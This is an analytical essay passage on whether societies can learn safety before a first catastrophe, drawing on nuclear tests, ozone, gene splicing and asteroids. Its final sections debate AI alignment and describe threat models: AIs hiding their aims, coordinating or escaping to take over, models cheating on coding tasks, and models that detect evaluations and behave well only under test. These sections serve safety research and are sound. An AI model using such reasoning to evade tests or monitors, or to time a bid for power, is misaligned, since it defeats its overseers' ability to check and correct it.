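Schulman gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a problem beyond these methods. Nobody could name an event that must never happen, since thousands of deaths were inevitable and people had not agreed on a number that would count as failure. Doctors gave patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and according to one physician's account the frantic prescribing probably did more harm than good. At the time, they had no standard for judging it a mistake. They could find out later because they had many patients to compare, but a catastrophe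 that happens once would not allow such a comparison.

But Schulman also argues that major accidents, from Three Mile Island to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, seldom came from something nobody could have known. Usually somebody had the relevant information, but the people in charge never received it or ignored it. If this also holds for new technologies, then encouraging reports and listening to junior experts could prevent many first disasters. However, Schulman's examples come from industries with decades of experience, and investigators can usually find someone who worried beforehand once they know an accident happened. The Comet, a new kind of aircraft whose makers missed the real fault even after the Elba crash, fits his claim less well.

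The Berkeley research is therefore good evidence that people can keep a well-understood technology safe for a long time with very few serious failures, but weak evidence that they could make an unfamiliar one safe from the start. By the rule of three, a million settings without a lost aircraft put the risk of losing one below about three in a million per setting, and a new technology has no comparable record. Duplicate checks and attention to small deviations also require someone to know what the right result looks like.

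Other practices depend less on experience. People can agree that a certain outcome must never happen even if they don't yet know what would cause it. They can also give junior staff the right to call a halt, provided that stopping is safe. The hardest practice to transfer is the most cautious one, shutting down when conditions go beyond what anyone has studied. Such conditions are rare for a reactor that has run for twenty years but normal for a new technology, so a developer who followed the rule strictly would never switch the technology on. Air traffic controllers and reactor operators can stop because regulators and a fearful public support them. Schulman notes that most organisations instead have competitors and conflicting aims.

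## Have societies adopted safety rules before the disaster came?

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky feared that whole societies were becoming as cautious as a crew that shuts down its reactor whenever conditions go beyond what anyone has studied. He thought this caution would make societies less safe.

### Wildavsky's objection

Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky wrote *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the journal *American Scientist*. "Without error there is no learning", he argued. If people may try only what they already know to be safe, they can't try anything new. First models are rarely reliable, but people can't learn from them to build a second generation if they never build the first. With fewer trials, more faults go uncorrected. Spending heavily to prevent imagined disasters also leaves less for unforeseen ones.

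In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that *resilience*, the ability to recover from trouble, is usually a better strategy than *anticipation*, the attempt to prevent trouble. Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that one of the book's principles is a "rule of sacrifice", by which the whole stays safe only if its parts take risks. For example, an economy can adapt because individual firms are free to fail.

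In the 1979 letter, he made an exception for the most likely or most dangerous evils, which he would still guard against. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a world so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe. People there "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover", but might exhaust themselves on evils that would never have happened. According to Short, *Searching for Safety* favours anticipation only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it.

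This test doesn't consider whether people could recover from the failure, so it favors resilience against a poorly understood danger even when recovery would be impossible. The rule of sacrifice also fails in that case, because it works only if the whole outlives its parts. Wildavsky's argument is therefore strong for the ordinary hazards he mostly wrote about, but for an unrecoverable failure it shows the drawbacks of precaution without offering an alternative.

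Short adds that Wildavsky relied too much on experience and too little on theory. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often through public health monitoring that governments set up in advance.

### Making errors survivable

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene splicing, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They expected regulators to have handled these risks badly, and were surprised by how sensible many of the strategies were.

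Their answer to Wildavsky's problem is to make errors survivable. Regulators begin with strict protections designed for the worst plausible case. They then deliberately test the most worrying possibilities instead of waiting for accidents, and watch what happens in use. As results come in, they relax or tighten the rules.

None of the five cases followed this plan completely. Americans mostly waited for pesticides to cause harm. Beekeepers began to notice dead bees in the 1870s. Researchers enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s, experts were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over. Learning from harm worked here because the harm was local and appeared quickly. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to emerge.

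The history of nuclear power gives Wildavsky's argument some support. Early regulators required a containment building that could withstand the worst credible accident. When manufacturers began to build much larger reactors in the 1960s, nobody could guarantee that containment would hold, so regulators concentrated on preventing the core from melting. Research on molten cores then stopped, on the grounds that cores were not going to melt. After Three Mile Island, the presidential commission concluded that even a completely melted core would probably have solidified on the containment floor, whereas the industry had assumed it would burn through. The determination to prevent meltdowns had left engineers ignorant about them, though experiments on molten fuel could have taught them more without an accident.

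### A calculation about the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set off a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. They could not test this by trial, so they relied on theory.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague at the Los Alamos laboratory chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they collided and that every reaction released the most usable energy that any likely reaction could. Then they compared the energy these reactions would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, although at around 100 billion degrees they were less than three times as large. A bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand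 tonnes of nuclear fuel to heat enough air to that temperature. The bomb used in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical work, said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski's work had "put the question really at rest", according to a transcript quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314. But the physicists were less certain at the time. Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the argument until the day of the test. When Konopinski and Teller wrote up the full calculation after the war, they called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

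They were right to keep checking. If a calculation gives a probability $p$ of disaster, there is a chance $f$ that it contains a serious mistake, and a mistake would leave a chance $r$ of disaster, then

$$\text{risk}=(1-f)\,p+f\,r .$$

Suppose $p$ is zero, $f$ is one in a thousand and $r$ is one in a hundred. The risk is still one in 100,000, all of it from the possibility of a mistake. An independent check might reduce that risk, but a more precise value of $p$ would not.

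### A calculation that missed a reaction

American physicists made such a mistake nine years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, and had treated the lithium-7 as almost inert. But the fast neutrons inside the bomb split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

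The Trinity physicists checked whether even the most dangerous assumptions could lead to disaster. They counted every collision as a reaction, which allowed for many reactions they had not studied. The Bravo designers instead estimated the expected yield by adding up the reactions they thought mattered, so a reaction they had dismissed could make the actual yield more than double their estimate. They could have set a safer limit by calculating the yield if all the lithium took part.

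Trinity is still a poor example of a society adopting a safety rule. A small group of physicists and officials made the decision in secret, and their calculation gave the result they hoped for. Nobody knows whether they would have cancelled the test if the calculation had shown a smaller safety margin.

The protection of the ozone layer is a better example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine in the upper atmosphere. One chlorine atom could destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules, and more ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause skin cancer. Morone and Woodhouse recount that the United States banned most sprays containing these gases without direct evidence of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators tend to do better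 when they know how a danger would arise, even if the technology is new.

But the ban was inexpensive and partial. Manufacturers kept using the gases in refrigerators, few other countries followed, and by the mid-1980s the world was releasing as many ozone-depleting chemicals as at the height of the controversy. Morone and Woodhouse thought international action improbable and suspected that the danger was smaller than people had feared. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the loss. Theory alone had been enough for an inexpensive ban in a few countries, but a binding global limit came only after people had seen damage.

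### Gene splicing in stages

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium infected a laboratory worker and spread, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In July 1974 he and other scientists called for a halt to the riskiest work of this kind. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in science, and everyone observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that research should continue under strict guidelines.

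In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research that banned six kinds of experiment and graded the rest by possible danger. Researchers had to do the riskier experiments in laboratories with air locks, using bacteria too weak to survive outside. With these precautions, a mistake would probably not start an epidemic.

Morone and Woodhouse describe how scientists tested the danger under this protection:

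- Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the laboratory bacteria. All the bacteria died within days.
- Researchers checked 64 laboratory workers repeatedly over two years and never found the bacteria in their stools.
- In a "worst-case" experiment, researchers tried to make a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into the bacteria and giving them to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus itself.

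Each result had gaps. Finding 64 workers clean can't exclude a risk of nearly 5% per worker, by the rule of three. People taking antibiotics were more susceptible to the bacteria, and critics pointed out that the one combination that made mice ill was a new route for disease. But the tests addressed separate steps towards an epidemic (escape, survival and harm), so a gap in one did not invalidate the others. The NIH relaxed its rules several times from 1978, and by spring 1982 no experiment was in a prohibited category.

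Some critics suspected that scientists had played down the danger to avoid outside control, and the NIH was both paying for the research and regulating it. Morone and Woodhouse don't find this persuasive, because the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role and experts there kept disagreeing in public.

It also helped that the gene-splicing moratorium came before a large industry existed, although *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate (2025)* points out that an early experiment that alarmed scientists also attracted entrepreneurs. *Regulation of Emerging Risks (2016)* argues that agencies usually wait for strong evidence of harm, and that by the time they have it the industry is powerful enough to resist them. It proposes temporary bans during which regulators organise experiments, and the moratorium worked much like this.

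Staged exposure depends on being able to start small. Reactors are harder to test this way. In the early 1950s engineers let water boil in small experimental reactors and learned that boiling did not make them unstable, although many had feared it would. But a deliberate meltdown in a large reactor would have the limitation Häfele saw in any full-scale test, because a meltdown could take many different courses. Morone and Woodhouse conclude that the atmosphere can't be tested in stages at all, because nobody can realistically simulate the whole of it.

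### A comet on another planet

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. This let people observe a planetary catastrophe without suffering one. In 1998, NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. It reached the target around 2010.

Craters and evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs had already convinced many scientists of the danger, and they proposed a survey two years before the comet's collision. The comet taught them little more about the risk to Earth, but it made the danger easier for politicians and the public to believe in. In 1979, *trial without error* had sounded like a paradox, but in this case people could learn from errors that had happened elsewhere or long ago.

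Astronomers can also check their progress in cataloguing asteroids without waiting for one to hit. Suppose a new telescope detects 200 large asteroids and 180 of them are already in the catalogue. If the telescope is as likely to see an unknown asteroid as a known one, the catalogue is about 90% complete. The estimate will be too high if some asteroids are hard for every telescope to see, for example because they stay close to the Sun. Even so, few other precautions provide such direct evidence of how much work remains.

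NASA has also tested a way to deflect asteroids. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger, and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

Asteroids are an unusually favourable case for acting before a disaster. They follow well-understood laws and don't change in response to precautions, no industry profits from allowing impacts, and surveys are cheap. Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the asteroids more than 140 metres across by 2020, yet astronomers had found fewer than half by then.

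### After Hiroshima

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing more than 100,000 people. Many scholars think that a norm against using these weapons is part of the reason. If so, countries adopted the norm after one disaster, but without first going through a much larger one.

The norm against using nuclear weapons took years to form. President Truman took personal control of any further atomic attacks before World War II ended, but in 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use such weapons on military targets, just as one would use a bullet. The norm's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of fearing retaliation. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, or the Soviet Union against Afghan fighters in the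 1980s, since neither opponent had any. But Britain and the Soviet Union may have seen no military advantage in using them.

Thousands of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could tell people what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but the bombings did not show what hundreds of much larger bombs would do or how a false alarm could start a war. A norm against deliberate use would have done little to stop the fighters at Volk Field in 1962, because their pilots believed a war had already begun.

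Castle Bravo was also a partial disaster. After the fallout, the United States closed a much larger area of ocean around its tests, and a worldwide campaign against testing began. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. Societies learn from a partial disaster in the usual way, through failure, but nobody can ensure that the first disaster will be small.

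### Successes that leave no event to count

These cases look encouraging until one asks whether the danger was real:

| Danger | What stood in for failure feedback | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb igniting the atmosphere | Theory | No |
| An epidemic from gene splicing | Staged exposure | Tests found little sign of it |
| Loss of the ozone layer | Theory, then visible damage | Yes |
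| A large asteroid impact | Observation elsewhere | Yes, but astronomers know of none on course for Earth in the next century |
| Nuclear war | A partial disaster | Yes |

People acted most carefully before any harm occurred in the cases of the Trinity test and the Asilomar conference, but there was probably little or no harm to prevent in either case. These cases show that people can investigate a danger in advance, but not that their precautions would have stopped a real catastrophe.

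When a precaution works, the result generally looks the same as if there had been no danger. Suppose people take precautions against 20 dangers, of which only four are real, and the precautions prevent two of those four disasters. The precautions will seem to have worked in 18 cases out of 20, or 90% of the time, but in 16 of those cases there was no real danger. A sceptic could look at the same record and call all 18 precautions a waste, including the two that prevented disasters.

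Morone and Woodhouse face this problem too. They started from the observation that risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, then looked for reasons. They admit that luck and delayed harm may explain part of the record. They also excluded weapons and other countries, which left out the 1984 chemical leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India. Their book first appeared in 1986, and *And Grappling With Its Risks*, a review by Lowrance, discussed it alongside Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger*.

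Comparing countries that took a precaution with countries that didn't can sometimes show what it achieved. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. In other countries, where the drug was sold, thousands of children were born with severely malformed limbs. Precautions against a global catastrophe can't be judged this way, because every country would share the outcome.

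### What caution costs

Precautions have drawbacks even when the danger is small. The rules on gene splicing probably delayed research by no more than two or three years, but they also started a political fight that Berg found "nightmarish and disastrous", according to the magazine Distillations. The law professor Gary Marchant argues more generally that regulators and activists hold back new technologies that are at least as safe as the old ones. That is an advocate's claim, but patients are harmed when they have to wait for a useful drug, and people rarely blame the precaution for that harm.

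Morone and Woodhouse reproduce estimates of what various American safety measures cost for each life saved:

| Measure | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Highway safety programmes | $140,000 |
| Reactor containment building | $4 million |
| Workplace limits on benzene | $300 million |
| Devices to remove hydrogen from reactors | $3 billion |

The money that would save one life by removing hydrogen could save about 21,000 on the roads. Differences this large support Wildavsky's complaint that societies spend carelessly on safety. But the estimates for reactors depend on how likely a severe accident is, which nobody can check. In 2011 hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings at Fukushima in Japan. The explosions themselves killed nobody, so the estimate may not have been far off, but such explosions were less remote a possibility than a figure of $3 billion might suggest.

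Caution is less of a burden if people can relax it when tests turn out well. The NIH's 1976 guidelines made no provision for revision, so proposals to relax them at first looked like attempts to break them. Rules can avoid this problem by stating in advance which test results would loosen or tighten them. Such rules also address part of Wildavsky's objection, because they require people to run the trials that would show whether the caution is necessary.

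### Does skill with one hazard carry over to the next?

Gregory Bateson's idea of learning to learn suggests that experience with asteroids or gene splicing might help societies manage other dangers, though it would help little if every new danger required its own methods. Burton points out a drawback that Bateson also noticed. The habits learners form this way save effort partly because nobody re-examines them.

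There is some evidence that lessons from one risk carry over to the next. The first alarm about the ozone layer concerned supersonic airliners. Scientists at Boeing and elsewhere initially worried about water vapour in the exhaust, but in 1971 Harold Johnston calculated that nitrogen oxides were a much greater threat. Research on the airliners led scientists to look for other human activities that could destroy ozone. The lesson helped with the next problem because both dangers involved the same chemistry.

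Safety methods can also carry over between dangers with different mechanisms. Gene-splicing laboratories used physical containment, much as reactors did. More recently, researchers have considered how to test gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. *Technology Governance* describes a recommendation that gene drives move from one phase of testing to the next only after meeting criteria set in advance. It also notes that the recommendations cover how to make decisions but don't set detailed safety standards. The first outdoor release of a gene drive that spreads by itself may also be much harder to limit than a laboratory experiment.

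People can draw the wrong lesson from technologies that are only superficially alike. In 1977 many Americans saw gene splicing as another nuclear power, and a leading Senate bill would have created a commission like the one that regulates reactors. But biologists could contain and test most of their risks, which reactor engineers could not, so an approach that suited one technology might not have suited the other. Morone and Woodhouse say their strategy should apply to virtually any risky technology, yet their own study of the atmosphere found neither containment nor realistic tests. IRGC's *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks* (2012) is more cautious, and warns that good practice from synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, may not transfer easily to other fields.

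Even high-reliability organisations built their skill by doing similar work thousands of times, but societies have dealt with only a handful of possible global catastrophes, and those had little in common. Bateson's learners also found out whether they had solved each problem before they met the next. When people take precautions against a catastrophe, they often can't tell whether the precautions worked or were never needed, so they don't know which habits to carry over to the next risk.

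## Will the failures of weaker AI systems teach what stronger ones require?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence look for faults in each system they build and apply what they learn to the next, which usually works in much the same way. They hope to transfer lessons between technologies that are more alike than reactors and gene splicing. Part of this work is *alignment*, making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. People disagree about whether alignment lessons from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe will hold for systems strong enough to cause one.

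### Before and after

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that they won't. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the development of AI into two periods. Before, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would succeed if it tried. Developers have to work out their alignment methods Before, and the methods have to work After. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that nobody can thoroughly test the methods "in the real conditions that matter". Societies usually muddle through by trial and error, but here "early errors wouldn’t leave survivors", as they put it in *Won’t we just muddle through, like always?*

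They compare the problem to testing a colleague, Bob, before making him dictator of a country. Appointing him mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. He could not order the army to intimidate parliament until he really was dictator.

Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into thinking it can seize power, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that people can fool, and that such an AI sees only fake weapons. A stronger AI that has built a real weapon or escape route understands it in detail. With a good theory of how AIs think, researchers might predict the stronger AI's behaviour from the weaker one's, but nobody would have tested the theory on an AI like the stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that letting several superintelligences police one another doesn't avoid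 the problem, because people would get only one chance to find out whether it worked.

A thought experiment about Newton's mechanics illustrates the danger of relying on a theory in conditions where it hasn't been tested. Suppose aliens had offered humanity great wealth for making a delivery to a distant star, and destruction for failing. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws could have cited an enormous record of correct predictions as evidence that they were ready. But Newton's laws fail near the speed of light, and almost the only hints would have been small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have needed great courage to refuse permission on those grounds.

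This argument shows that conditions will change in an important way, but not how likely the methods are to fail after the change. A reader pointed out in an online discussion of the book that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trouble specifically because an AI able to take over has a motive to misbehave that a weaker one lacks. That motive matters only if the AI wants something its developers don't, so the danger depends largely on whether they could discover this before the AI is able to take over.

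Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warning signs would help. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they recount the loss of the *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors to detect damage. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company made a few more deep dives without trouble. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

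Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the *Titan*'s failure that measurements are of little use without a theory of what they mean. But the hull gave a measurable warning eleven months before it failed, and they acknowledge that experts had guessed the technical problems in advance. OceanGate ignored knowledge that other people had. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody has such knowledge about AI, and they compare the field to alchemy, but that is a separate claim that the *Titan*'s failure can't settle.

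### What makes a try critical

The *first critical try* is the first time an AI system is in a position where its misbehaviour could be unrecoverable. A critical try need not be dangerous. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water would not get a second chance if it were poisoned, but people drink without worrying because it almost certainly isn't.

People have also done difficult things correctly the first time. Astronauts landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after engineers had learned what they needed from less dangerous work that was similar enough. Developers can likewise learn from AI failures that fall short of catastrophe. They might even catch a system trying to take over and study its methods. The specific worry about AI, which the phrase "first critical try" doesn't capture, is that the safe cases may not be similar enough to the dangerous one.

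How many critical tries there will be, and whether people can avoid them, depends on which AI systems could overpower humanity:

| Who could take over | What a catastrophe would require | How people might avoid this position |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them communicating unobserved |
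| Many systems acting separately within a short time | Enough of them seek power at about the same time | Very hard, because cutting off communication is not enough |
| Many systems acting separately over a long time | Enough of them seek power, and people fail to correct it | Notice and correct each case before the next |

The first position looks the most avoidable, but avoiding it may lead to the second. If people need other AIs to defend themselves against one powerful AI, those other AIs may together be strong enough to take over. AIs that never communicate could still act at the same time if a war gave them all an opportunity, or if one AI's attempt encouraged the rest. People have more chance to learn when the attempts are further apart. If one AI escapes onto servers in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people have those six months to deal with the first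 and prepare for the second.

People may not know when a critical try is happening. Even if they get through it, they may face another when developers build a more powerful system. The risk of ruin adds up over repeated tries unless people use each success to make the next system safer.

### The case for many chances

General-purpose AI systems already exist, and none can overpower humanity. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that developers will therefore have had many attempts at alignment before they build one that can. He expects AI to improve continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times. He also expects people to use AI to get better at defending themselves and at studying how to control it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues for many layers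 of defence, since no single insight will solve the problem.

Barak thinks the story of Bob leaves out most of Bob's career. There would be many generations of Bobs, who would work as interns, then as managers, and perhaps as real mayors and provincial governors before anyone made them dictators. To surprise everyone at the end, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly throughout, while still making mistakes in their other work. Barak considers this possible but very unlikely. He expects any failures to grow in size, so people would see them long before one could kill everyone.

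The number of copies in use also makes secrecy harder. Suppose 500 copies of an AI each attempt something forbidden, and their developers have a 1% chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch at least one is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx99.3\% .$$

But this assumes that the copies act and that their chances of escaping notice are independent. Copies of the same system may reason alike, so if one decides to wait, the others may too.

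A reader replied to Barak that continuous progress "does not change the need to generalize across" the gap between failures people can study and failures that kill them. Barak did not really deny this, but he thinks developers can cross the gap in small steps, applying what they learned from the first $n$ systems to system $n+1$. He also thinks they would notice if a method began to work less well.

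The small steps help only if faults remain visible along the way, and another reader described a case where they would not. Suppose every AI above some level of ability can reliably hide its aims, but only much more capable AIs can take over. Developers could then study dishonest systems only below the first level, and their methods would have to keep working up to the level where takeover becomes possible. Systems that are bad at hiding their aims may also differ in important ways from those that are good at it.

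Another example from the same discussion shows how a gradual change could still end abruptly. In it, an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act when the estimate reaches 23%. For 22 days it behaves perfectly, so its developers have nothing to correct. If they could trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would act on day 18. They would then have a failure to study, but only by running an 18% risk of catastrophe.

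An AI might also act too early without being tricked. If it expected a stronger rival to replace it, even a 10% chance of success might seem better than waiting. Barak also doubts that a system would hold back for several generations so that a later one could succeed, since it would have to care about its successor's aims as much as its own. His argument is strongest if AIs have different aims and some are impatient, and weakest if they are content for any of them to achieve a shared aim.

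Barak accepts that people might explain away one failure after another until a very large one occurs. Humanity would then have had "many shots and missed them all". NASA's managers explained away foam strikes in much the same way.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that there will be time to learn. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience over trying to prevent one hypothetical disaster. Resilience could help keep any single AI from becoming strong enough to take over. However, a company can use its most powerful system internally long before its customers have adapted to the previous one. Barak agrees that it would be risky for a developer to use its AI only internally and face no competition.

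### Catching and correcting faults

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan for learning by trial and error without letting the errors become catastrophes. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan covers "early AGI", systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. It assumes that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to work out from theory how to align these systems.

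Developers would train a model and then examine it in many ways, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour, reading its written reasoning, and using interpretability tools to look for meaningful patterns in its internal activity. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change the training and try again. They would keep watching the model after release and do the same if new signs appeared. In a modest example from its own work, Anthropic reports that it found partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks, and partly corrected this by changing the training.

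The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and the second is that a model that no longer shows them is very likely to be aligned. The second is more doubtful, because repeated testing could select a model that evades the tests.

A simple calculation shows when this would matter. Let $a$ be the chance that a training attempt produces an aligned model, and $s$ the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

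$$\frac{(1-a)s}{a+(1-a)s}.$$

Suppose each of six tests misses a misaligned model one time in five. If the misses are independent, a misaligned model passes all six about once in 16,000 times. But the tests may share a weakness. If there is a 1% chance that a misaligned model has some ability that defeats all six, then $s$, the chance that it passes them all, is about 1%.

With that value of $s$, the result depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the first one to pass has only a 1% chance of being misaligned. If just one attempt in a hundred does, the chance is about 50%. Developers don't know which case they are in, but the number of failed attempts is evidence. They would need about two attempts on average to get a pass in the first case and about 50 in the second, so a pass after a long series of failures should worry them.

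Anthropic recognises this problem. It suggests that developers with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the cycle thousands of times without weakening the tests much, while a set of only two or three might become unreliable after a handful of repeats. To find weaknesses the tests share, it wants researchers who know all of them to try to build deliberately misaligned models that can pass. Success would show that the tests need work, but failure would give only limited reassurance, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

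Anthropic expects both hypotheses to become less reliable once AI reasons much better than people do, since such a system might find ways around the tests that no human would think of. It hopes that by then developers could use the earlier, aligned systems to do much of the safety research. The plan therefore offers a way to reach the difficult part of the problem with better tools, but it doesn't guarantee that those tools will be good enough.

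### Have developers met the hard problems yet?

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks that most current models are fairly well aligned, but that this is little evidence of whether later ones will be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that the evidence so far does not rule out alignment being as difficult as the Apollo programme, rather than about as difficult as building the steam engine.

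Part of Hubinger's reason concerns oversight. When a person can read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, developers can keep correcting the model until it gets it right. They lose this check if the model's work becomes too complicated for anyone to judge. At the time, Hubinger thought developers had barely met this problem, because a person could still understand even long transcripts.

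He also considered three ways in which a model might acquire bad aims that its developers' checks would miss. He had estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem in early 2024, and he reviewed them in 2025:

| How it might happen | Estimate in early 2024 | What he thought by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text creates harmful aims by itself | 5–10% | Less likely than he had thought (1–5%) |
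| Further training brings out a harmful character that the model has learned to imitate | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, rewards seeking resources and power | 20–25% | Developers had hardly begun this kind of training |

The second row includes a reason a method might stop working as models improve. A weak model will imitate a superintelligent AI badly, so training will favour other characters. The misaligned characters found so far often behaved like villains from science fiction and wrote their plans in their reasoning. A more capable model could imitate a superintelligence well enough for training to reward the imitation, and if that character were misaligned, it might hide it much better.

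Hubinger's estimates are personal judgements, and the argument about characters is partly speculative, but his main point is sounder. If alignment becomes hard only when models do work that people can't check, we would expect earlier models to behave well whether the later problem is easy or hard. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence either way.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that even an easy problem could be fatal if people had only one try. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, and it allegedly ran into a wall. Steam pumps stay in one place, so seventy years of work on them had given nobody a reason to think about brakes.

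Readers objected that successive AI systems are much more alike than a pump and a vehicle, since a new model may be largely a bigger version of the last. This objection is fair as long as developers keep using similar designs. But Cugnot's problem came from a new use of steam, and developers keep finding new uses for AI too. They can't learn how a model would behave if it ran a company for a year by watching it only answer questions.

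### When a system suspects a test

Passing a test is good evidence about ordinary use only if the AI system would behave the same way in both. A system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. Pilots also know when a flight is simulated, but an airline can usually assume that they want to land safely either way. Developers can't assume the same about an AI system's goals, because the test is supposed to check them.

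Models are becoming good at recognising tests. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple statistical tools to read the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The tools could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use, and correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. By December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a model it tested before release considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

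If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour seems to be 0.3% by the rule of three. But if it suspects 96% of the tests and, in the worst case, always behaves well when it suspects one, only the other 40 are informative, and the bound rises to $3/40$, or 7.5%.

Even those 40 may be less informative than they look, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model:

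| | Previous model | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified tests | 72% | 80% |
| Disclosed that it was aware of a test | 11% of interactions | 2.3% of interactions |

The newer model was better at spotting tests, but a researcher who looked only for explicit statements of suspicion in the models' outputs would have concluded the opposite.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave just as well outside a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four advanced models. The models may have behaved well because they had no tendency to sabotage the research. To find out, researchers need to compare a model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it does not. Tools like those of Nguyen and colleagues may help researchers tell these cases apart, since the tools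 don't depend on what the model writes.

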